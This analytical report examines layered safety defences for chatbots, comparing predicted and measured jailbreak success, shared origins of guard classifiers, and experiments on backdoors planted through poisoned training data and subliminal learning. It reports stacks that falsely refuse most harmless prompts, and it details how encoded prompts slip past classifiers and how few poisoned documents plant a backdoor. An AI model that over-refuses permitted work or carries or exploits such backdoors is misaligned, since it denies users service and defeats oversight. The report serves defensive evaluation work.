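A developer who has tested each layer separately can predict how the stack will perform by counting the behaviours on which every layer failed. This is better than multiplying the layers' failure rates because it uses the actual overlap between their failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared such predictions with direct attacks on six assembled stacks protecting Vicuna.

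| Stack | Predicted attack success | Measured | Best single layer in the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six layers, without the guard classifier | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Early and middle probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and perturbation layer | 59% | 66% | 65% |

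None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone. The six-layer stack outperformed its strongest layer, perturbation, but by only 7 percentage points, less than half the margin predicted from the separate tests. Multiplying the six layers' rates would have given a far worse prediction, about 14 per cent, though part of that error comes from counting Vicuna's own refusals six times.

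So few attacks got past all seven layers that the test could not show whether the full stack performed differently from the guard classifier alone. On Llama 2, the seven layers let through none of 300 attempts. Without the guard classifier, the other six let through 6 per cent. The rate expected from separate tests of the layers was 1 per cent, and the best of those six let through 5 per cent on its own.

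Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions among the layers. But chance variation between attack runs may explain much of it. If two runs against unprotected Vicuna each succeed on 74 per cent of behaviours, with a φ of 0.62, both succeed on only 67 per cent. A prediction for a two-layer stack based on those runs would therefore be a 67 per cent success rate, while the measured rate would be 74, even though there were no layers to interact. The gaps for the four pairs were about that size. The effect should be larger with six layers, since a behaviour is predicted to be stopped if any one of six runs happened to fail.

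Either way, the separate tests made the stack look safer than it was. Separate tests can also make a stack look less safe than it is. In the companion study, Alotaibi and colleagues predicted that 19 per cent of behaviours would get through six layers without the guard classifier, but the attack produced no prompt that all six accepted. The two stacks differed, because the companion study's token-anomaly filter was much more effective, holding attack success to 35 per cent by itself, compared with 74 per cent in the other study. Still, a developer who saw only one of these studies would wrongly conclude that the error always runs in one direction.

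A layer that rewrites the prompt may make the system less safe. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 53 of 100 prompts with the perturbation layer and to 42 of the same 100 without it. The difference could be due to chance. But if altering a prompt makes the chatbot less likely to refuse, most of the altered copies will get a harmful answer, and the majority rule will then select one of those answers. The guarantee that a stack catches at least as much as its best layer does not cover layers that rewrite the prompt.

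### What the stack refuses

The seven-layer stack on Vicuna refused 83 of the 100 matched harmless prompts. The expected number was 60, the number of prompts that at least one layer refused when tested alone. The stack refused all 60 and another 23 that no layer had refused alone.

This gap cannot be due to randomness in the attack, because the harmless prompts involved no attack and the result was the same in all three repetitions. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the refusal prompt and the perturbation layer together cause refusals that neither causes alone, and that the probes then read activations these two layers have already changed.

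The separate tests were somewhat encouraging because the layers tended to refuse the same harmless prompts. This overlap kept the combined refusal rate for those prompts to 60 per cent, compared with 81 per cent if the layers' refusals had been unrelated. But the assembled stack refused 83 per cent, so that advantage disappeared.

The stack refused 398 of a second set of 400 harmless prompts, taken from a benchmark of requests that chatbots tend to refuse by mistake. The separate tests implied about 360 refusals. Vicuna alone refused about 16 per cent of this set, and adding only the guard classifier raised that to 35 per cent.

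Nobody could deploy such a stack. Adding six layers to the guard classifier reduced the main attack's success rate from 3.0 to 2.3 per cent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. It also raised refusals of the matched harmless prompts from 26 to 83 per cent. A developer would choose the layers and their thresholds more carefully, so the 83 per cent is not typical of commercial products. But a developer who tested each layer of a better stack separately would also miss extra refusals like the 23 here.

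Luo and Han (2026) are more optimistic in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. They tested 15 defences and 19 attacks and concluded that well-chosen combinations of defences make a chatbot substantially safer with little loss of usefulness. However, they measured usefulness on ordinary instructions, which are much easier to recognise as harmless than the matched harmless prompts in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. In that study, the middle probe blocked 26 per cent of the matched prompts but less than 2 per cent of the ordinary instructions used to set its threshold. Luo and Han's results might therefore hold for a company whose users rarely ask about sensitive subjects, but might not for one serving doctors or security researchers.

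False refusals also depend on the main model. Llama 2 refused half of the matched harmless prompts with no safeguards added, and every prompt in both sets with all seven layers. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) likewise found that the same defence can cause very different numbers of false refusals on different models. A vendor's figure for false refusals, measured with one chatbot, may not hold for the buyer's chatbot.

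### Guards from four makers

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested only one guard classifier, so their study can't show whether adding a second one from another company would have helped. Karne (2026) compared guards from four makers in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, but did not test them against an attacker: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. Three other monitors read the activations of the main model, Google's Gemma 4.

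Karne focused on 344 harmful requests that Gemma refuses in one wording and answers in another, because a guard matters most when the main model would answer. Each guard's threshold let it flag 1 per cent of 10,000 harmless prompts. The best guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of the 344 harmful requests, and Llama Guard 3 missed 321.

Adding a second maker's guard, WildGuard, to gpt-oss-safeguard and letting either one block reduced the misses from 153 to 108. But the pair flagged 1.8 per cent of harmless prompts, nearly twice as many as gpt-oss-safeguard alone. When Karne loosened gpt-oss-safeguard's threshold until it flagged that many by itself, it missed 116, so adding WildGuard caught only eight more than changing the threshold did.

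When Karne instead tightened both thresholds so that the pair flagged no more than 1 per cent, the pair missed 163 requests, more than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. None of the 21 possible pairs beat the best single monitor under this limit, and a stack of all seven monitors missed 184.

The pair failed mainly because each guard had to use a stricter threshold for flagging requests to offset the other's false alarms, and so caught less. Shared blind spots were only a small part of the problem. If the two guards' misses had been unrelated, the pair would have missed 149 requests instead of 163, which is hardly better than the 153 that one guard missed. Correlations may look low here because Karne selected requests that are nearly all hard, and correlations tend to be lower when difficulty varies less.

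This pair did improve when Karne averaged the two guards' scores instead of letting either one block, and it then missed 133 requests at the same 1 per cent. A second vendor can evidently help, but in this case the buyer would have to combine the scores, and averaging made most pairs worse than the best single monitor. Retraining one guard helped much more. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on several wordings of each request, including harmless ones, and it then caught 89 per cent of the harmful requests that Gemma would answer, up from 24 per cent.

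### What a rule that counts vendors would leave untested

Alotaibi and Ahmed's figures do not apply directly to current products. Both chatbots they tested date from 2023, most of the safeguards were simple techniques rather than commercial classifiers, and the tests covered only single prompts, not long conversations or agents. Layered safeguards have improved since, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

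The tests are more useful as a guide to what a buyer needs to know. The guard classifier's value depended on the attack, the middle probe's value depended on the main model, and the number of false refusals depended on which layers were used together. None of this would appear in a record of who made each layer, or in the documents the NSA asks for when one company makes both layers. Certifying each layer separately, as the NSA requires, would not reveal it either. For example, the likelihood filter could have scored perfectly in a test against the fixed attack.

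Encryption gateways are better suited to separate certification than safety layers are, because neither gateway affects how well the other works. Safety layers can change each other's inputs, and their false refusals count toward one shared limit.

Buying from two vendors could make the necessary test less likely. Each vendor can test its own classifier, but only the buyer has both classifiers and the main model together. A single company that sells two layers can at least attack them as a pair and include the results in its case for independence. The implementation independence route would suit AI better if it required those results.

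A test of a safeguard stack under attack must include the main model without any safeguards, or nobody can tell which blocked prompts would otherwise have worked. It also needs several runs. After two runs on Llama 2, the correlation (φ) between attacks on the undefended model was estimated at 0.50, and no pair of safeguards had a higher correlation. A third run lowered the average correlation between runs to 0.30, and eight pairs of safeguards exceeded that average.

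## What published records show about the shared origins of safety classifiers

The NSA accepts products from two manufacturers as independent because it presumes that different companies use different code. Makers of safety classifiers publish enough to check a similar presumption about their products, at least in part. Their papers and model cards (short documents released with a model) often name the base model, the training data, and the people or models that labelled the data. A buyer can use these records to check whether two classifiers share any of these sources, but not to learn how often they miss the same cases.

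### Eight classifiers and their origins

The table below covers eight classifiers from seven makers. Most of its entries for base models and training sets come from *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which lists the origins of 18 classifiers. Other entries come from the makers' own documents: Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), and the IBM paper *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024). "Private" means the maker describes the data only as its own, and a dash marks anything unconfirmed. HH-RLHF is a public Anthropic dataset that records which chatbot replies people preferred.

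| Classifier and maker | Base model and its maker | Training examples | Source of labels | Harm categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, Meta | Llama 3.1, Meta | HH-RLHF and private data | — | 14, from the industry group MLCommons |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B, NVIDIA | Llama 3.1, Meta | Nemotron-Safety-Guard-Dataset-v3 (514,617 examples) | — | A preset list or the buyer's own |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, NVIDIA | Gemma 3, Google | Nemotron Safety Guard v3, private and synthetic data | People, with Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral models for some synthetic examples | NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 list or the buyer's own |
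| ShieldGemma, Google | Gemma 2, Google | HH-RLHF and private data (10,500) | — | Four: sexual content, dangerous content, hate, harassment |
| Granite Guardian 3.0, IBM | Granite 3.0, IBM | HH-RLHF prompts and synthetic data | Three people per example for about 10,000 examples | IBM's own |
| WildGuard, Allen Institute for AI | Mistral 7B, Mistral | WildGuardTrain (86,759) | — | Harmful or not, and refusal or not |
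| Qwen3Guard, Alibaba | Qwen3, Alibaba | Private data (1.19 million) | Mostly Qwen models, checked against some human labels | Alibaba's own nine |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI | gpt-oss, OpenAI | Private data | — | The buyer's own policy |

The label column has the most gaps, and these gaps matter because a classifier learns from its labels what to treat as harmful. IBM and Alibaba give the most detail, and their methods have little in common.

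IBM started with 7,000 pairs, each made of an HH-RLHF prompt and an answer from one of three language models. Three people hired through DataForce independently labelled each pair. Padhi and colleagues list 18 of these annotators, all in the United States. IBM then had people label 1,000 more pairs for which an early version of the classifier made its least certain predictions, and about 2,000 synthetic pairs.

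Alibaba had several of its Qwen models vote on a label for each unlabelled example, using a small set of human labels as a reference. Another of its models, Qwen3-32B, then corrected errors in the labels. On examples that people had also labelled, the vote reached an F1 score above 0.9. F1 combines the share of harmful cases a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1, or 100 as a percentage.

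### What rival makers have in common

Eight classifiers make 28 pairs. All but one of these would satisfy a two-vendor rule, since only NVIDIA has two classifiers in the table. Of the 27 pairs from different makers, six have a documented link:

- Llama Guard 3 and Nemotron Safety Guard have the same base model.
- Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian, which make three pairs, all draw on HH-RLHF.
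- Qwen3Guard and Nemotron 3.5 both have labels from a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. NVIDIA doesn't give the exact version, but it is probably the one Alibaba used.
- Granite Guardian and Nemotron 3.5 both learned from text that Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B had written.

Some of these links are stronger than others. A shared base model gives classifiers nearly all their language ability before fine-tuning. Shared use of HH-RLHF may matter much less, because Meta, Google and IBM could have picked different prompts from it, and at least IBM collected its own labels. A buyer could reasonably worry about a shared base model and ignore some of the other links.

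However, six is a minimum. At least five of the seven makers keep some or all of their training data private, so outsiders can't check it for overlap. The count also leaves out the web text used to train the base models, and Ghanem expects that text to overlap between vendors.

Comparing the names of datasets can miss overlap too, because one dataset may contain another. According to *WildGuard* (2024), WildGuardTrain combines synthetic prompts with real conversations and examples that annotators had written for earlier datasets. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes how other developers trained a new classifier on WildGuardTrain and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to sort the harmful examples into 14 categories. A buyer could not tell from the name GLiGuard that the classifier has a connection to the Allen Institute or OpenAI.

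Companies borrow methods as well as data. IBM wanted training prompts that look harmful but are not, such as a question about how to smash a tennis ball. It adapted the instructions WildGuard's developers had used to generate such prompts, and took ten prompt categories from XSTest, a public benchmark. NVIDIA and Alibaba both report their classifiers' scores on the same benchmark.

No two makers in the table use the same published list of harm categories, but the lists have similar contents. Only Meta uses the list from MLCommons. IBM's and Alibaba's lists both include violence, sexual content, unethical behaviour and jailbreaking, which means manipulating a model into ignoring its safety training. Alibaba's also includes politically sensitive topics, which IBM's does not.

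The wider list that Wu and colleagues compiled is more concentrated, with 14 of its 18 classifiers built on a Llama or Qwen model. Meta and Alibaba built 11 of those 14 on their own models, which accounts for much of the concentration. The other three are Nemotron Safety Guard and two sizes of PolyGuard, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute built on Qwen 2.5. Alibaba's Octopus also uses Qwen 2.5, while the Allen Institute's other classifier, WildGuard, has a base model from a different company.

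### Classifiers sold by somebody other than their maker

A buyer can also get the same classifier from two suppliers. NVIDIA offers Meta's Llama Guard 4 and IBM's Granite Guardian alongside its own classifiers on its developer platform. NVIDIA's pages for the two models, *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* and *Granite Guardian 3.0 8B*, each carry a notice that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed the model.

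Mozilla.ai, a company that makes tools for AI developers, offers a software wrapper for Meta's Llama Guard 3. According to its documentation page, *Llama Guard*, the wrapper passes the user's prompt and the 14 MLCommons categories to the model, which returns a verdict. A company that already ran Llama Guard 3 and added Mozilla.ai's wrapper as a second layer would be running the same classifier twice.

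Both platforms name the maker, so neither case is really rebranding. But the cases show that a two-vendor rule for AI would have to count the companies that trained the classifiers, not those that supplied them.

Nemotron 3.5 is harder to classify. NVIDIA offers it under its own name as a ready-to-run container, but NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Overview* states that the base is Google's Gemma 3. NVIDIA trained a LoRA adapter, a compact set of corrections added to Google's four billion weights, instead of retraining all of them. The new product reads images and can apply a policy the buyer writes, but it is still largely Gemma. A buyer who paired it with another company's classifier based on Gemma 3 would have products from two manufacturers built on the same base model.

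CSfC treats a company and its subsidiary as one manufacturer, but it has no similar rule for a company that licenses its central component from a rival. That arrangement is common enough among classifiers to need its own rule.

### The NSA's questions for two pairs of classifiers

For classifiers, the equivalents of the NSA's questions to a manufacturer that supplies both encryption layers are questions about the base model, training data, label source and team. The table compares Nemotron Safety Guard on these points with a rival company's classifier and then with another NVIDIA classifier.

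| Question | With Meta's Llama Guard 3 | With NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Same: Llama 3.1 | Different: Llama 3.1 from Meta, Gemma 3 from Google |
| Training data | Different names, but some of Meta's is private | Overlapping: Nemotron 3.5 also learned from Nemotron Safety Guard v3 |
| Label source | Unconfirmed | Probably overlapping, since the two have data in common |
| Team | Different companies | Same company; whether the people differ is unconfirmed |

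Under manufacturer diversity, the pair from Meta and NVIDIA would pass without anybody answering these questions, while the pair from NVIDIA would need special approval. The documents give no clear reason to prefer the first pair, which has a common base model and possibly different data, over the second, which has different base models and some common data.

The NSA's "fundamental requirement" is that the two code bases differ significantly. NVIDIA's pair meets this requirement and the two-company pair does not if the base model counts as the code base, but NVIDIA's pair may not meet it if the training data does. Anyone adapting the rule to AI would have to specify which of these must differ, and should decide by which one causes more joint misses when shared.

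The two NVIDIA classifiers also differ somewhat in method. Nemotron 3.5 can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which NVIDIA trained it to do using examples from two large Qwen models. A company could make a much stronger case for a classifier paired with a rule layer. A rule layer has no base model or training data, so the company would have nothing to disclose about it under the first two questions. In Yang's tests, such pairs also came closest to failing independently.

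Ghanem makes a similar criticism of IEEE Standard 1012, an engineering standard for checking software. Under the standard, a checker is independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two organisations can meet all three conditions while fine-tuning the same base model, as Meta and NVIDIA have done.

### Testing whether two models have a common ancestor

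A buyer can check the maker's claim about the base model. Training starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents statistical tests of whether two models started from separate sets of random weights.

The tests rely on the arbitrary order of a model's hidden units, which are small steps in its calculation. Each layer contains thousands of these units, and reordering them along with their connections doesn't change the model's output. Every order is equally likely at the start, and ordinary training treats all the units alike.

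Suppose the models are A and B. If they are unrelated, a shuffled copy of A should resemble B about as much as A itself does. If somebody made B by fine-tuning A, the first unit of A will resemble the first unit of B, the second will resemble the second, and so on. Shuffling A's units destroys this match. The simplest test makes T shuffled copies of A and calculates

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar to B as A is) / (T + 1)

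With 99 copies, the lowest possible p is 0.01, meaning that a match this close would happen by chance only 1 time in 100. A faster version pairs each unit of A with the most similar unit of B, checks how closely the paired units follow the same order in A and B, and combines the results from all layers.

Zhu and colleagues ran the tests on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture and identified all 69 related pairs. For the faster version, the probability of so close a match by chance was too small for a computer to store as an ordinary number. One of the related models was built from Llama 2 and further trained on 750 billion tokens (words or word fragments), more than a third of the amount Meta used to train Llama 2 itself. Makers normally fine-tune safety classifiers on far less, so the tests should identify their base models easily.

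A maker could shuffle a classifier's units to hide its base model. Zhu and colleagues therefore devised another test, which matches the two models' units twice, once with each of two sets of weights that have to be shuffled together. If the two matchings agree, the models are related. The test worked even after the researchers had retrained single layers from scratch, and it works for models of different sizes. For example, it found which parts of Llama 3.1 8B were kept when Meta cut it down to make the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

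That example matters for safety classifiers because two of them share an ancestor even though their base models have different names. Wu and colleagues list Llama 3.2 as the base of the smallest Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3.1 as the base of Nemotron Safety Guard. A form that recorded only the name of the base model would not show the shared ancestor.

The tests need both models' weights. Anyone can download the weights of the classifiers in the table, but a company that sells its classifier only as an online service usually keeps the weights secret. A certifying body could require the company to share them in confidence. Other tests use a model's outputs instead of its weights. According to *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), these tests also require the original developer's training data, and either a great deal of output or retraining several models. A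 buyer could hardly run them without that developer's help.

A bigger limitation is that the tests are not designed to detect shared training data. Zhu and colleagues define two models with separate random starts as independent, even if their makers trained them on identical data or trained one on the other's outputs. To check for false alarms, they trained two models on the same dataset from different random starts. As intended, the tests showed no convincing sign of a relationship.

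This definition suits a developer who suspects someone has copied its weights, but it is much less suitable for a buyer who wants classifiers with different blind spots. Qwen3Guard and Nemotron 3.5 would presumably count as independent, although a Qwen model labelled some of the training data for both. To detect overlap in training data, Ghanem suggests that makers disclose their sources and that testers plant recognisable items in public sources. If tests show that a model was trained on a planted item, its maker must have used that source.

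### How differently the classifiers behave

Makers could object that classifiers with a shared origin need not make the same mistakes, because each company adds its own data, policy and tuning. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* makes a version of this argument, crediting much of Granite Guardian's performance to its training data, including work by hired annotators and examples from IBM's own attacks on its older models.

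An experiment with one base model supports the objection. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), which describes LR-Guard, compares three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each fine-tuned on a different public dataset with the same method. The table shows their F1 scores.

| Training data | Aegis 2.0 test | WildGuard test | ToxicChat test |
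|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

On each test, the version trained on the matching dataset did best, beating the next-best by about 6 to 13 points. The fine-tuning data clearly changed how the classifiers behaved. But some of the gap probably reflects different ideas of what counts as harmful, because each dataset's creators also decided the correct answers for its test.

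Commercial classifiers with a common base also differ. In Wu and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3 scored 73.1 and Nemotron Safety Guard scored 86.0, so the two must have disagreed on a fair number of prompts. The classifiers in the test also made different kinds of mistakes. ShieldGemma flagged harmless prompts much more often than it missed harmful ones, while Llama Guard 3 8B, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard did the opposite.

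Two classifiers from one company can differ even more. Alibaba makes both Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard, and both are based on Qwen3. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports similar average F1 scores across languages for their largest versions, 87.1 for Qwen3Guard in its more lenient mode and 88.4 for YuFeng-XGuard. But on S-Eval, a set of disguised harmful prompts used in tests for *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), YuFeng-XGuard caught 95 per cent and a mid-sized Qwen3Guard caught 65 per cent. Adding YuFeng-XGuard to that Qwen3Guard would therefore cut the misses from 35 per cent to at most 5 per cent.

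That result may overstate how well YuFeng-XGuard performs. S-Eval also comes from Alibaba, and at least five of its creators also worked on YuFeng-XGuard. A buyer could not count on the same improvement against prompts from other sources.

Classifiers can also disagree without adding protection when layered. Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. Its strict mode treats controversial text as unsafe, and its loose mode treats it as safe. On English prompts from the Aegis benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. These gaps are as large as many of the gaps between different companies' classifiers. Yet strict mode flags everything that loose mode flags, so a stack of the two would catch exactly what strict mode catches alone.

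The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found that Alibaba's classifier became more permissive about borderline cases when researchers doubled the proportion of safe examples in its training data. According to the report, classifiers from different makers also follow different safety policies, which leads to conflicting labels. Some of the measured disagreement between vendors is therefore about what counts as unsafe, and a second vendor with a more lenient policy may add very little protection.

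To separate these two kinds of disagreement, a buyer needs to know which harmful prompts each classifier missed. Wu and colleagues give error rates for each classifier but not for pairs. Karne does report on pairs, and one pair supports the makers' objection. WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which have different base models, missed the same requests only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

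Even the test may share an origin with the classifiers. Wu and colleagues used the majority verdict of three language models, one of them a Qwen model, as the correct answer. The five classifiers that scored highest on prompts all had Qwen base models. Wu and colleagues suggest that Qwen models are a better starting point, which may be true, but a classifier could also score well partly because it agreed with a related judge, including when that judge was wrong.

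Classifiers with different origins can also miss the same harmful prompts. Some of the prompts in this test hide a harmful request in a simple code, such as Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits. The first Llama Guard, WildGuard and Octopus all had an F1 score of zero on the coded prompts, meaning they caught none of the harmful ones. They come from Meta, the Allen Institute and Alibaba, are built on Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, and have different listed training sets. Octopus was even trained on data from S-Eval, the source of the test's harmful prompts. Judged by their published origins, these three would have made one of the most diverse stacks available, but the second and third classifiers would not have caught any of the harmful coded prompts that the first missed.

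## Experiments on flaws inherited through shared data and base models

The NSA also wants two manufacturers so that an adversary who corrupts one supplier can't defeat both layers. This risk is largely separate from ordinary classifier mistakes, because two layers could make unrelated mistakes in every test and still share a backdoor, a hidden flaw that has no effect until a particular trigger appears in the input.

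Running both classifiers on labelled prompts won't reveal a backdoor unless one of the prompts contains the trigger. Records of a classifier's origins are therefore more useful than such tests against a corrupted supplier, though they are little help in estimating how often two layers miss the same prompts. Whether a second vendor helps depends on where the corruption enters.

### How many corrupted documents it takes

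Developers train base models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of that text, which would make larger models harder to corrupt. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

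The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents. Larger models received more clean text, as is normal, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much as the smallest. For the two smallest sizes, the researchers also tried half and double the usual amount of text. They trained every combination three times.

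The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, a score for how improbable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training in models of every size tested. With 100, the attack failed in all of them. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text.

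The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a version of Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

Writing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and that earlier researchers found it harder to plant a backdoor that bypasses safety guardrails. Because many safety classifiers have 8 billion parameters or fewer, the experiment's limit on model size matters less than its limit on training text. Its largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens, while Meta trained even Llama 2 on about 2 trillion.

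### Two vendors that read the same web pages

If the attacker needs a fixed number of documents, a second vendor makes the attack only slightly harder. Enough corrupted pages to affect one company's model are also enough to affect the model of any other company that collects the same pages. The same trigger would then work on both classifiers.

Companies filter the web differently, which gives some protection. If each of two vendors keeps 40 per cent of the attacker's pages, an attacker who publishes 250 gets about 100 into each vendor's training data, which was too few in the experiment. Publishing 625 gets about 250 into each, which was enough. Filtering therefore forces the attacker to publish more pages, but one set of pages can still poison both vendors' models. This is an inference from the experiment, since Souly and colleagues did not test two vendors' products.

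Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, came closer to doing so. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B to sort computer security alerts into malicious and harmless, on either clean data or data in which about a tenth of the examples were corrupted. The corrupted examples were alerts about one user. The table shows how many malicious alerts about that user each classifier missed. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how many would be missed by a stack in which either classifier can raise the alarm.

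| Which classifier had corrupted data | Llama classifier missed | Qwen classifier missed | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 71% | At most 20% |
| Llama only | 100% | 71% | 71% |
| Qwen only | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When only one vendor's data is corrupt, the stack is as good as its clean classifier, which may be very good or poor. Using different base models doesn't help if both vendors use the corrupt data.

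The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks from the 100 per cent figures, though. The alerts were synthetic and simple. Both corrupted classifiers scored 82.7 per cent on the general test, while an untuned Qwen model scored 17.3 per cent. Those scores add up to 100, as they would if the untuned model had called every alert malicious and the corrupted classifiers had called every alert harmless. Karlsen and Eilertsen give no separate figure for malicious alerts about other users, so the corrupted data may have made both classifiers miss malicious alerts about any user, instead of planting a narrow flaw. Either way, the same data produced the same failure in models from two companies.

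### Whether fine-tuning removes a flaw in the base model

Two vendors that start from the same corrupted base model can also inherit the same flaw, unless their own training removes it. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened one of their backdoors, but they left open whether such flaws survive the training that turns a base model into a product.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor planted in pretraining data can survive later training on clean data. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on partly corrupted text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. They tested two kinds of trigger. With the more effective one, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 93 per cent of test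 prompts, compared with 52 per cent for the 1.7-billion-parameter agent and 13 per cent for the smallest. With the other trigger, even the largest agent did so on only 10.5 per cent of prompts.

These models were trained on 100 million corrupted tokens (0.1 per cent of 100 billion), far more than the roughly 420,000 in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used for the models that wrote gibberish. The largest agent still occasionally responded to the trigger when Hu and colleagues cut the corrupted text to about 500,000 tokens.

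*MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports a test on a news classifier, not a safety classifier. The researchers planted a flaw that made a language model reveal its confidential instructions, then fine-tuned the model on clean data to classify news. The flaw still worked about 40 per cent of the time. The model classified 91.55 per cent of texts correctly, compared with 91.68 per cent for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so the flaw could not be detected from its accuracy.

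If a flaw inherited from a shared base model made two classifiers each miss 40 per cent of harmful prompts containing the trigger, 16 per cent of those prompts would get past both if the classifiers' failures were unrelated. The figure would be 40 per cent if both missed the same prompts. Nobody in these studies fine-tuned two safety classifiers from one corrupted base model to find out which figure is closer.

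But not all of a classifier's weaknesses come from its base. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) examines Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a model fine-tuned for security work. The model classified commands with a mechanism inherited from its base, but it could misclassify commands that had been rewritten to do the same thing in a different form, even when the base classified them correctly. Fine-tuning had introduced this weakness. If another vendor fine-tuned the same base differently, its classifier might well catch those commands, so a shared base is a reason to suspect that two classifiers have the same flaws, but doesn't prove it.

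### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pick up a trait from training data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A teacher model receives an instruction to love cats, and then continues lists of random-looking numbers.
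2. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tune a student model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often answers "cat", although its training data never mentioned animals. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5 7B. The effect did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

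The theoretical explanation assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights. In a simplified version, the teacher's weights equal the student's plus a small change Δ. On any input, their outputs then differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J contains how much each output changes when each weight changes. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The inner product of that direction with Δ is |JΔ|², which can't be negative, so the student's weights move towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, whatever the training data is about. The argument doesn't hold if the student starts from different weights.

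More complicated traits, such as backdoors, can pass this way too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught a teacher model to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained students that shared the teacher's base model on lists of numbers it generated. The students answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and on none of the others. To get this result, the students had to learn from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next number. Students that saw only the numbers themselves reached at most 17 per cent, even with 50 times as much data.

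### How much depends on a shared base model

In most tests with ordinary training data, using a different base model stopped the transfer or nearly stopped it. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen model to count letters, then trained student models on its answers to unrelated questions. A student with the same base improved from 27 to 60 per cent accuracy. A student built on NVIDIA's Nemotron got 9.5 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for a similar model whose teacher had no special training. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, likewise found that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass between Qwen and the open model OLMo in either direction.

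*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did detect transfer between different models, but it was much weaker than between models with the same base. The study used many small models and measured the probability that each student gave to the teacher's favourite animal. When teacher and student had the same base, 97 per cent of students scored higher than every student in a control group, compared with 14 per cent when the architectures differed. Among these higher-scoring students, the probability typically rose by 35 percentage points with the same base and 2.5 points across architectures.

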